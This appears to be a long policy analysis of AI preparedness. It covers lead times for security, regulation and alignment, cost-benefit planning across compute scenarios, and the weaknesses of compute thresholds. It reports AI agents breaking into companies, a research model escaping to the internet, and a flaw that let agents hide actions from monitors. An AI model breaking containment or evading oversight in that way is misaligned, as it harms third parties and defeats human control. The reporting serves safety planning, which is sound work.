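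Technical measures can be much quicker. The Zero Energy test suite took five months to build, although test suites have to be replaced once models pass them. Security upgrades can take weeks, as OpenAI found after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter network restrictions, and software that inspects models' activity as they generate each token. This monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers. OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity that triggered a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

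OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it made these changes, but the full upgrade took longer. By 19 August, a significant number of research workloads were still waiting for secure environments. The length of a pause is therefore only a minimum estimate of the lead time that security work needs.

Nobody knows how long safety research will take, because its central problem, alignment (making highly capable systems reliably follow human intentions), remains unsolved. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower AI development, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from a solution, even with AI's help. This is one group's judgment, but AI companies have not shown that a solution is close.

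The table shows how likely each measure is to be late if work starts today, using the earlier example of a capability with a 10% chance of arriving within three years.

| Preparation | Example | Time needed | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of a security upgrade | OpenAI, August 2026 | 2 weeks | 0.1% |
| New test suite | Zero Energy | 5 months | 1.5% |
| Light transparency law | SB 53, counted from ChatGPT's release | Nearly 3 years | 9% |
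| Broad regulation | EU duties for high-risk systems, counted from the proposal | 6 years 8 months | 21% |
| Solving alignment | Lifland's view | Many years | Unknown |

AI could shorten some of these times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, accepts that some work can wait for better AI. For example, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery, searching for drugs without it now has limited value. But the paper argues that AI would not necessarily speed up treaty negotiations much, and that terms of office would still last for years. Officials also need time to learn a subject before they can judge advice about it. For measures that depend on these processes, it is safer to plan on today's lead times.

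### What 2026 showed about readiness

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels of concern, High and Critical. It first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that on 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model was Critical. OpenAI gave Astra that rating at the start of September. The move from High to Critical took about seven months, which is long enough to build one test suite but less than a tenth of the time between the EU's proposal and its high-risk duties.

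By then, AI models had broken into several companies. OpenAI's agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at other companies by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. Others can take warning from a break-in only if the company responsible reports it promptly. Google's models broke in in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired.

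OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities that let them move between systems and reach the internet.

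OpenAI says it resumed training on 1 October after fixing the problems the agents had found. In a separate pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that neither organisation had verified this.

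OpenAI was not ready for the models it was training. It added much of its containment after the first break-in, and the first round of work did not prevent the September escape. Containment takes weeks or months to put in place, and OpenAI had been rating models as High since February, so it had enough time but started late. OpenAI has since acknowledged that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

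Pausing training can also create time to prepare by delaying the next model. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Six weeks is enough for some of this work but is only about 3% of a four-year lead time.

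Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends, and attributes the difference to competition and investors. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that includes limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, but calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable".

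Outsiders can't easily check how much time such a delay adds. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. It still accepts that the company changed its schedule in some way, because Anthropic had mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That is reasonable evidence of a change, but it doesn't show that the extra weeks made the next model safer.

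These events are weak evidence about training compute. OpenAI has not disclosed how much it used for Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether the new cyber abilities came from a larger run or better methods. High and Critical are categories, and the time between them depends partly on when OpenAI ran its tests and how cautiously it read the results, so the seven months between them is not a sound basis for projecting growth.

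The pauses could distort the compute record. If the compute used in the largest run would otherwise grow fivefold a year, a six-week delay would make it about 17% smaller on a given date than without the delay. Someone who tracked only finished runs might mistake this for a shortage of money or chips, though data on chip sales and data-centre construction would show there was none.

### Can small probabilities justify anything?

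A critic could object that the rule justifies too much, because any measure looks worthwhile if the disaster it guards against is large enough, however unlikely.

A large possible loss justifies an expensive measure only if the loss is likely enough. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a fifth of a $1 trillion loss. If the loss has a 10% chance, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.2 × $1 trillion, or $20 billion. Even if the true chance is 1%, the benefit is $2 billion and the measure still pays for itself. If the chance is one in a million, the benefit is only $200,000. The loss would then have to be 5,000 times larger, or more than 40 years of world output, for the measure to break even.

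The objection is serious when the conclusion depends on an enormous harm and there is almost no evidence about how likely that harm is. OpenAI's 2018 standard of "reasonable potential" was stricter than that. A useful check is to divide the probability by ten and see whether the measure still looks worthwhile.

Stopping AI development can carry remote dangers too. Amodei opposes stopping it partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anyone who supports a permanent ban because of a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe must also consider a one-in-a-million chance that the ban leads to a lasting dictatorship. There is too little evidence for either number to base the decision on it, so the decision has to depend on probabilities that forecasters can estimate at least roughly.

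Unstable forecasts limit how early a date the rule can use. If being late is 99 times as bad as being early, then by the same calculation a measure should be ready by the date by which there is a 1% chance of arrival. But forecasters who move their medians by several years within months can't reliably distinguish a 1% date from a 0.1% date. The 10% date is uncertain too, but it depends less on the most speculative part of the forecast.

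### Early measures and the wrong rules

Starting early also risks writing rules for the wrong technology. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and the EU has since postponed some of the Act's main duties. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for setting good norms early, noting that the last significant international agreement on outer space stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. But a bad early rule could last just as long.

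However, much of a long lead time goes into work that doesn't depend on the details of the rule. A regulator has to hire technical staff, obtain legal powers and arrange access to models whatever limit it eventually sets. If that takes three years of a four-year project, the regulator can set the detailed limits in the fourth year, using three more years of evidence. Starting early then wastes much less work if the first guess about the technology is wrong.

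Waiting for evidence before starting anything is riskier. Amodei had proposed transparency rules first and binding rules later, while expecting powerful AI within one or two years. *Transformer* replies that if a light transparency law took three years, there is little reason to expect legislators to pass a stricter one in less than a year. Amodei has since called for binding requirements now, which partly answers the criticism, but Congress would still have to pass them.

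Some agreements are harder to reach once the parties have better information. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the United States and China agreeing in advance that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. While neither knows who will win, both may prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

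## Choosing preparations for each assumption about compute

A measure can be urgent and still not be worth its cost. Data centres that can keep out a foreign intelligence service might be essential if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, but largely wasted if spending levels off. Nobody knows which will happen, so planners have to choose measures without relying on a single forecast.

### A procedure for choosing

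The procedure below uses the three compute scenarios and adds a research feedback loop, in which AI labour speeds up AI research even without more chips.

1. Give a probability to each of sustained growth, slowing growth and flat spending, and a separate probability to the feedback loop.
2. List the possible measures. For each one, estimate its cost, its lead time, how easily someone could reverse it, and its benefit in each case.
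3. Keep the measures whose benefit exceeds their cost in every case.
4. Add any other measure whose average benefit, weighted by the probabilities, exceeds its cost.

The feedback loop has its own probability because it could happen under any of the compute scenarios. There is little evidence for setting that probability. In a pilot study described in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance that, at some point in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. These figures are only a rough guide, because something other than the feedback loop could cause such a speed-up.

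The benefit of a measure is the harm it would prevent on average, allowing for the chance that it comes too late. If a measure would prevent $10 billion of harm when in place on time, but has a 30% chance of coming too late to prevent any, its benefit is $7 billion.

The choice of preparations should take into account the harm they could do as well as the money they cost. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, point out that premature regulation can favour large companies over start-ups and hinder defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued.

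Sarma and colleagues also sort policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. The policies they consider worthwhile regardless of timing include building technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track capability trends, and forums for international coordination. These would stay useful even if a new kind of AI replaced today's models. Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and staff then checked and revised it, but readers can assess this reasoning for themselves regardless of how it was drafted.

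### Four measures worked through

All the figures in this example are invented. Costs and benefits are in billions of dollars.

| Measure | Cost | Lead time | Reversal | Benefit: sustained growth | Benefit: slowing growth | Benefit: flat spending | Benefit: feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | 1 | 1 year | Easy | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Defences against AI-assisted attacks | 4 | 2 years | Fairly easy | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
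| Workforce programme | 6 | 2 years | Fairly easy | 5 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Data centres secured against foreign spies | 12 | 3 years | Hard | 24 | 8 | 2 | 16 |

The workforce programme helps most if growth slows. If AI improves very fast, jobs change before anyone can redesign the courses, and if it hardly improves, fewer people need retraining. The secure data centres are most valuable if growth is sustained, because each new model is then much more dangerous if stolen than the last. They also matter in a feedback loop, because a thief would get a model that can help build better ones.

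The evaluators and the defences are worth their cost in every column, so planners can adopt both without agreeing on any probabilities. The other two measures do need them. Suppose sustained growth has a 50% chance, slowing growth 35% and flat spending 15%, and that the feedback loop has a 20% chance whichever of these happens. The loop column then gets a weight of 20%, and the other three share the remaining 80%, which gives them 40%, 28% and 12%. The average benefit of the secure data centres is

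0.40 × 24 + 0.28 × 8 + 0.12 × 2 + 0.20 × 16 = 15.3

This is more than their cost of 12, so they are worth building. Now suppose the chance of sustained growth falls to 20%, while the chance of slowing growth rises to 50% and that of flat spending rises to 30%. The weights become 16%, 40%, 24% and 20%, and the average benefit falls to 10.7.

| Measure | Cost | Average benefit, sustained growth at 50% | Average benefit, sustained growth at 20% | Choice |
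|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | 1 | 3.8 | 3.7 | Adopt at both |
| Defences against AI-assisted attacks | 4 | 7.6 | 7.3 | Adopt at both |
| Workforce programme | 6 | 6.4 | 7.2 | Adopt at both |
| Data centres secured against foreign spies | 12 | 15.3 | 10.7 | Build at 50%, not at 20% |

Only the decision on the data centres changes, and only when the probability of sustained growth drops below about 28%, if the other two scenarios gain equally. On these figures, two planners who put that probability at 35% and 60% should choose the same four measures.

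A higher chance of a feedback loop can reverse the decision again. If the chance of sustained growth stays at 20% but the chance of a loop rises from 20% to 40%, the average benefit of the data centres goes back up to 12.04, just above their cost. So someone who is confident that compute growth will slow may still have reason to build them.

Planners can also commit the money in stages. Suppose $2 billion of the $12 billion pays for a year of design and staff vetting, which must precede construction anyway. At the end of the year they know which case they are in, and they build only under sustained growth or a feedback loop. With a 20% chance of sustained growth, this plan gains $1.4 billion on average, whereas committing to the whole project at the start loses $1.3 billion. If planners watch only hardware and so can't recognise a loop, the gain falls to about $0.5 billion.

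### When the probabilities are guesses

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the first step of this procedure. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of AI risks. Forecasters have no records of similar events, as car insurers do, and no rules from which to calculate the odds, as poker players do. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

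This objection applies to some inputs more than others. Spending plans and chip sales provide some basis for the probabilities of the compute scenarios, but there is no similar evidence for the probability of a feedback loop or for how much harm a measure would prevent. The third step, however, needs no probabilities, and it is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend. They want policymakers to prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong.

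For the remaining measures, planners can borrow methods from climate economics that don't need probabilities. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes one, max-min, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and says its choices are often too conservative. In AI planning, each option's worst outcome will usually occur in the most dangerous future on the list, so max-min would in effect plan for that future alone.

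Another method minimises regret, the difference between a decision's outcome and the best possible outcome. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used it to rank climate policies across 100 models. It calculated each policy's largest regret in any of the models and preferred the policy for which this was smallest.

In the example, if planners build the secure data centres, their regret is greatest under flat spending, at $10 billion, because they have spent $12 billion for a benefit of $2 billion. If they don't build, their regret is greatest under sustained growth, at $12 billion, because they miss a benefit of $24 billion that would have cost $12 billion. Considering this decision on its own, planners therefore minimise their maximum regret by building.

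The method's main weakness is that it would give the same answer if sustained growth had a 1% chance. It is useful when planners have no idea how likely the scenarios are, but it ignores good evidence that a scenario is improbable. Whoever draws up the list of scenarios also has a lot of influence, because a single extreme scenario can decide the result.

### What each assumption favours

| Assumption | Measures it favours | Why they suit it |
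|---|---|---|
| Sustained growth | Safety research aimed at systems not yet built, security for model weights, safety cases before large runs, emergency powers | Dangerous abilities could arrive before ordinary lawmaking can respond |
| Slowing growth | Regulation in stages, independent evaluators, workforce policy | Institutions have time to learn from each generation of models |
| Flat spending | Defences against misuse, plans for recovering from attacks | Existing abilities become cheaper and reach more people |
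| Feedback loop | Monitoring inside laboratories, triggers agreed in advance, plans ready to use | Progress can speed up without any new data centres |

If training compute keeps growing, safety research has to look beyond current models, because models will be far larger by the time a new method is ready. The most useful problems to work on are those that get worse as models improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives one example. As AI systems produce work that is harder to check, people may come to rely on other AI systems to audit it. Researchers would then need a way to tell whether those auditors are reliable.

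Security matters more as training runs get larger, because anyone who copies a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run. Bernardi and colleagues note that a small team with the weights can often remove a model's safeguards cheaply.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Developers usually discuss safety cases for the release of a model. If models improve very quickly, it makes sense to require one before a large training run as well, because models can cause harm before they are released. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into another company during an evaluation, before any release. Nobody can know before a run exactly what the model will be able to do, so the safety case would have to depend on containment and show that the laboratory could keep control of the model even if it turned out more capable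 than expected.

Emergency powers would let officials stop a training run or withdraw a model within days. They cost little to create and can be ready before anyone needs them, but a government could abuse them. A power is easier to justify if it covers only a few defined emergencies and expires unless legislators renew it.

Even slowing growth multiplies the compute of the largest run by 78 by the end of 2030, so much preparation is still needed. But regulators have more chances to correct their mistakes than they would if growth didn't slow. They could begin with incident reports and outside access to models, and leave detailed limits until later. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest counting the evidence a policy would produce as one of its benefits, along with any reduction in risk.

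Independent evaluators are useful in every scenario, but slower growth gives them time to build a record. Sarma and colleagues explain why independence matters. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians didn't learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public ranking was tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the one it released. Leading benchmarks also tend to stop being informative within two years, so evaluators need continuing funding to write new ones.

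Workforce policy depends less on forecasts than most other measures do. Sarma and colleagues suggest adjusting it as changes in jobs and productivity appear. If compute growth slows, a government could expand training in the occupations that are actually losing work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reason to expect businesses to adopt AI at different speeds. Small and medium-sized businesses employ 60% of the world's workers, and many lack the expertise and equipment to adopt it quickly.

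If spending stays flat, the main change is in who can use existing abilities. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. If algorithms keep improving at the top of the range that *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers possible, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030.

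Preparations for a feedback loop shouldn't wait for visible growth in hardware. Sarma and colleagues think laboratories should track how much of their research is done by AI, since outsiders would have to guess this from indirect signs. They expect competing companies to be reluctant to share these figures, so governments or industry groups may have to organise the sharing.

It would also help to agree in advance what counts as a warning. Sarma and colleagues propose reassessing plans once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest a similar trigger in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, because people may never agree that something serious is happening if each step is modest. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 is about half that threshold, though it may not measure exactly the same thing. The figure was below 1% six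 months earlier, so an annual review would be too slow.

### Adapting to abilities that spread

Most measures for sustained growth in compute try to control which models companies build and who can use them. Bernardi and colleagues argue that this becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, because governments would have to supervise ever smaller developers. Such control also blocks good uses. A model that refuses all questions about viruses may hinder a terrorist, but also students and medical researchers.

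They recommend putting more effort into adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI abilities that people already have. They divide it into avoiding harmful use, defending against it, and limiting the damage afterwards. For a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid, the three might work like this:

- International agreements make it more likely that police will catch the attackers, which discourages some of them from trying.
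- Grid operators use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their software, so that more of the attacks fail.
- Hospitals have backup power and engineers have practised restarting the grid, so a successful attack kills fewer people.

Society has to repeat this work as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out, and measuring whether they work. They call a society resilient if it can do this well. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure this resilience and notes a tension between preserving existing systems and changing them. Adaptation can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues write that it took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

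The time available to prepare depends on the gap between an ability's first appearance and its general availability. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this gap an adaptation buffer. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She compares trying to keep a given ability from people who would misuse it to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where each bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

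A rough calculation shows how long a buffer might last. Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability costs $500 million to train, and the ability becomes widely available when that cost falls to $5 million. Chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the cost falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year, and the buffer lasts about three years. If algorithms improve 16x a year, the median rate that MIRI's study found for catching up with existing models, it lasts about 17 months. If spending is flat and algorithms improve 1.3x a year, it lasts about seven years.

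The buffer ends at once if somebody steals the model or a developer publishes its weights. Toner therefore supports delaying open releases for a limited time, but not trying to permanently prevent an ability from spreading. Better forecasts can also lengthen the buffer by letting defenders start earlier. For example, laboratories can test how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon before such help is widely available.

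The security publication Lawfare applies the idea to restricting access to AI models that are strong at hacking. If defenders get such a model first, they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. But AI seems much better at finding weaknesses than at helping people write fixes, and system administrators then have to install those fixes without interrupting users. Restricting access also delays the model's benefits for everyone else.

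Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and international conflict. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools, but they have never lived with machines more capable than humans.

### Challenges that cannot be left to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the world Toner finds hardest, in which AI research accelerates and produces a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. They argue that some problems will arrive before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can help with them, though they see limited value in preparing for advanced nanotechnology now. Many others who expect this acceleration think everything depends on alignment, because AI takes over if alignment fails, and superintelligence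 can solve the remaining problems if it succeeds.

One danger is that a small group of people could use moderately capable AI to take control of a country. Superintelligence might arrive soon afterwards, but the group would control it, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. This danger is expected to come earlier than an AI takeover, because a takeover should be easier when the AI has willing human partners who already have some power.

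Some opportunities also disappear as AI becomes more capable. AI researchers can influence companies now by refusing to work for those that cross agreed limits, but they will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs. Leaders would also have less time to make decisions. At ten times its actual pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

Much of what MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend takes fairly few resources. Governments could train civil servants before a crisis and let them use the best AI models. Companies could decide in advance how their models should behave in unusual situations, such as when a president orders something that may violate the constitution. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that an acceleration may never come, but they think it more likely than not this century. They also say that little would be lost if much of the preparation turned out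 to be unnecessary.

This argument is strongest for sustained growth and the feedback loop, though several of the measures would be useful anyway. For example, a civil service that understands AI is better at regulating it even if it advances slowly. Other proposals depend much more on the forecast. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that speeding up algorithmic progress now could make a later acceleration less abrupt, because fewer improvements would be left to find. If that reasoning is wrong, the policy only makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, and nobody can undo the discoveries.

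### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, see AI as a normal technology that people will be able to control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank presentation of the argument, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. The two consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They think the greater dangers come from people using AI for their own ends, whether in crime, war or ordinary business.

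They also argue that measures to protect against superintelligence can make these other dangers worse. Licences for developers and bans on open-weight models would concentrate AI in a few companies. Many products would then depend on the same models and share their weaknesses, much as computer worms could spread widely when most computers ran Windows. If an attacker stole a restricted model, a society that had relied on the restrictions would have few other defences.

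They would rather invest in resilience, and divide the measures into four groups. Three of these should help whatever happens to AI:

- protecting institutions such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building up technical knowledge in government and requiring transparency from developers
- developing early warnings and defences, and protecting whistleblowers

The remaining group includes open model releases and more competition, which could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement, adds that resilience also matters for risks that build up gradually across society.

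The events of 2026 count against part of this view. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a system to prove itself in less important settings before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, but nobody had trusted OpenAI's agents with such decisions when they broke into Hugging Face. Testing a system before people rely on it does not protect others from damage it causes while its developer is still testing it. But better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the agents regardless of why they attacked, which supports the case for strong defences outside the laboratory.

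Open release also makes it harder to change course. A government can stop future releases, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. In the procedure, open release might have a large benefit under flat spending and do large net harm in a feedback loop. Releasing models only after a delay would keep some of the benefit while leaving time to see which case applies.

People with opposing views of AI can agree on most of the other measures. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls the idea that AI is merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct. Narayanan and Kapoor, Bernardi and colleagues, and RAND all support better evidence about AI risks and more international cooperation. A planner who can't decide between the two views can start with these measures.

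### Planning only for the middle of the range

It is tempting to pick the median forecast and prepare for that. *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead sets out four scenarios for 2030, developed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
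| Progress slows | Longer tasks on a computer, as a useful assistant that struggles to learn new skills | Antibiotics, with fewer discoveries after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks that take people a month, with high-level direction | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Most work that a person could do remotely, learning new skills on the job | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

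The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible. The stalled scenario already resembles what the models of 2026 can do. The scenarios describe capability, so they don't correspond exactly to the assumptions about compute. Progress could be slow despite sustained growth in compute if returns are poor, and it could accelerate under flat spending if there is a feedback loop.

In the worked example, a planner who looks only at the median scenario can reject a preparation that is worth its cost. Suppose sustained growth has a 45% chance, slowing growth 37.5% and flat spending 17.5%, and the feedback loop still has a 20% chance. The median compute scenario is slowing growth, in which the secure data centres bring a benefit of $8 billion, less than their cost of $12 billion. Averaged over all the cases, the benefit is $14.5 billion, so they are worth building. Sarma and colleagues warn against planning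 around comfortable futures that seem likely, and note that tools designed for a harder scenario often work in an easier one.

### Treating a slowdown as safety

Slower growth in compute can delay dangerous abilities without preventing them. Whitfill and colleagues forecast a four-year delay in reaching a one-month time horizon, but the delay helps only if people use it to prepare. A regulator that responds to the slowdown by starting a four-year project four years later will be no better prepared when those abilities arrive.

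Pessimistic forecasts of AI progress can make this mistake more likely. Sarma and colleagues point out that such forecasts may reduce investment but may also make people complacent. If a government cancels its defences because compute has stopped growing, existing hacking abilities will still get cheaper. In the worked example, the defences would still have been worth $6 billion and cost $4 billion. The delay may also not happen if AI labour can replace experiments.

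### Expecting only larger versions of today's systems

Planners may also prepare for models that do the same things as today's, only better. New abilities don't always come from larger training runs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where models didn't improve gradually as they grew but became much better when people prompted them to work step by step. Toner worries about a similar jump in hacking, where a new technique could suddenly make already downloadable models much more dangerous. There would then be no adaptation buffer.

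The OECD's accelerated scenario includes AI that learns new skills while in use. Evaluators who tested such a system only once, before release, could not be sure what it would be able to do a month later. They would have to test it repeatedly, and its developer would need some way to limit or undo what it had learned. Planners who imagined only higher-scoring versions of today's models would have no reason to prepare either measure.

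Nobody can prepare separately for every ability that might appear, so it helps to ask how much each measure depends on assumptions about the model. A filter that blocks known hacking methods works only if attackers keep using them. A plan to restart the power grid doesn't depend on how the grid fails, so it would still work if the attack came from a small model using a new method.

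## Setting rules and agreements in terms of compute

To prepare for more capable AI, the EU and several US states already impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of FLOP, and some proposed treaties would ban runs above a limit. Growth in training compute prompted these rules, but it also makes them go out of date.

### Why laws count training compute

A regulator who wants to act before anyone uses a dangerous model needs something to measure before the model exists. Training compute is suitable because a developer has to plan the number of chips and the length of the run in advance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, and that data-centre operators may be able to check a developer's figure. Training compute also roughly tracks capability, so a high enough threshold exempts most small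 developers without anyone having to test their models.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, test it against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission after reaching the threshold or learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*). The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models itself. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

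California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 requires developers of models above this threshold to publish information about them and report serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

All these laws rely on developers to report their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that none had an independent technical way to check the figures. Outside estimates are a poor substitute when a model is near a threshold. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate compute for models whose actual compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.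 Epoch AI has also published two estimates for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which fall on opposite sides of the American threshold.

### How many models the thresholds cover

Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only two of the 33, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. The list stops in mid-2025, so the current numbers are higher.

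Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organisation GovAI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

The number of models above a fixed threshold would keep rising even if growth at the frontier slowed. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion and only about three models a year come close to the largest run. The number of models above 10^26 rises from about 10 in 2027 to 61 in 2030, because more developers reach a level that only the leaders could once afford. A regulator must then either find staff to oversee dozens of models or raise the threshold.

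### Why a fixed threshold stops working

Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at the size of the largest current training run. If the largest runs grow 5x a year, they will be 25 times the threshold after two years. Something like this has already happened in the EU. Grok 4, which xAI released less than a year after the AI Act became law, was trained with about 50 times the compute of the Act's threshold.

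If algorithms improve 3x a year, a given capability needs only a ninth of the compute after two years. A developer could then match a model that once took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the American threshold, using 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and would have no duties under the American laws.

Because of these two trends, a regulator must raise the threshold fivefold every year to cover only the leading developers, but lower it threefold every year to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability. Two thresholds that started out equal would differ by a factor of 225 after two years, so no single threshold can serve both purposes for long.

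How soon a capability can be trained with less compute than a threshold specifies depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. At 3x a year, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will fall below even the EU threshold in about two years. At 16x a year, the median rate for catching up with existing models, the fall would take ten months. If spending is flat and algorithms improve only 1.3x a year, it would take nearly nine years, and a fixed threshold would be much more useful.

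### Compute used after training

Ord has pointed out that a threshold on training compute also leaves out inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing rules and found none that attaches a duty to inference.

By the estimate Ord used, 100 times more training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute, so a tenfold increase in training compute is worth about a 32-fold increase in inference compute. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American threshold, and let it reason 32 times longer than usual. The model would perform roughly like one trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP but would not trigger the law.

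Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that the cost of the extra reasoning is a partial safeguard. If a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference compute, only people with large clusters can use it dangerously, and large clusters are easier to monitor. The safeguard weakens as chips get cheaper.

### Three ways to repair a threshold

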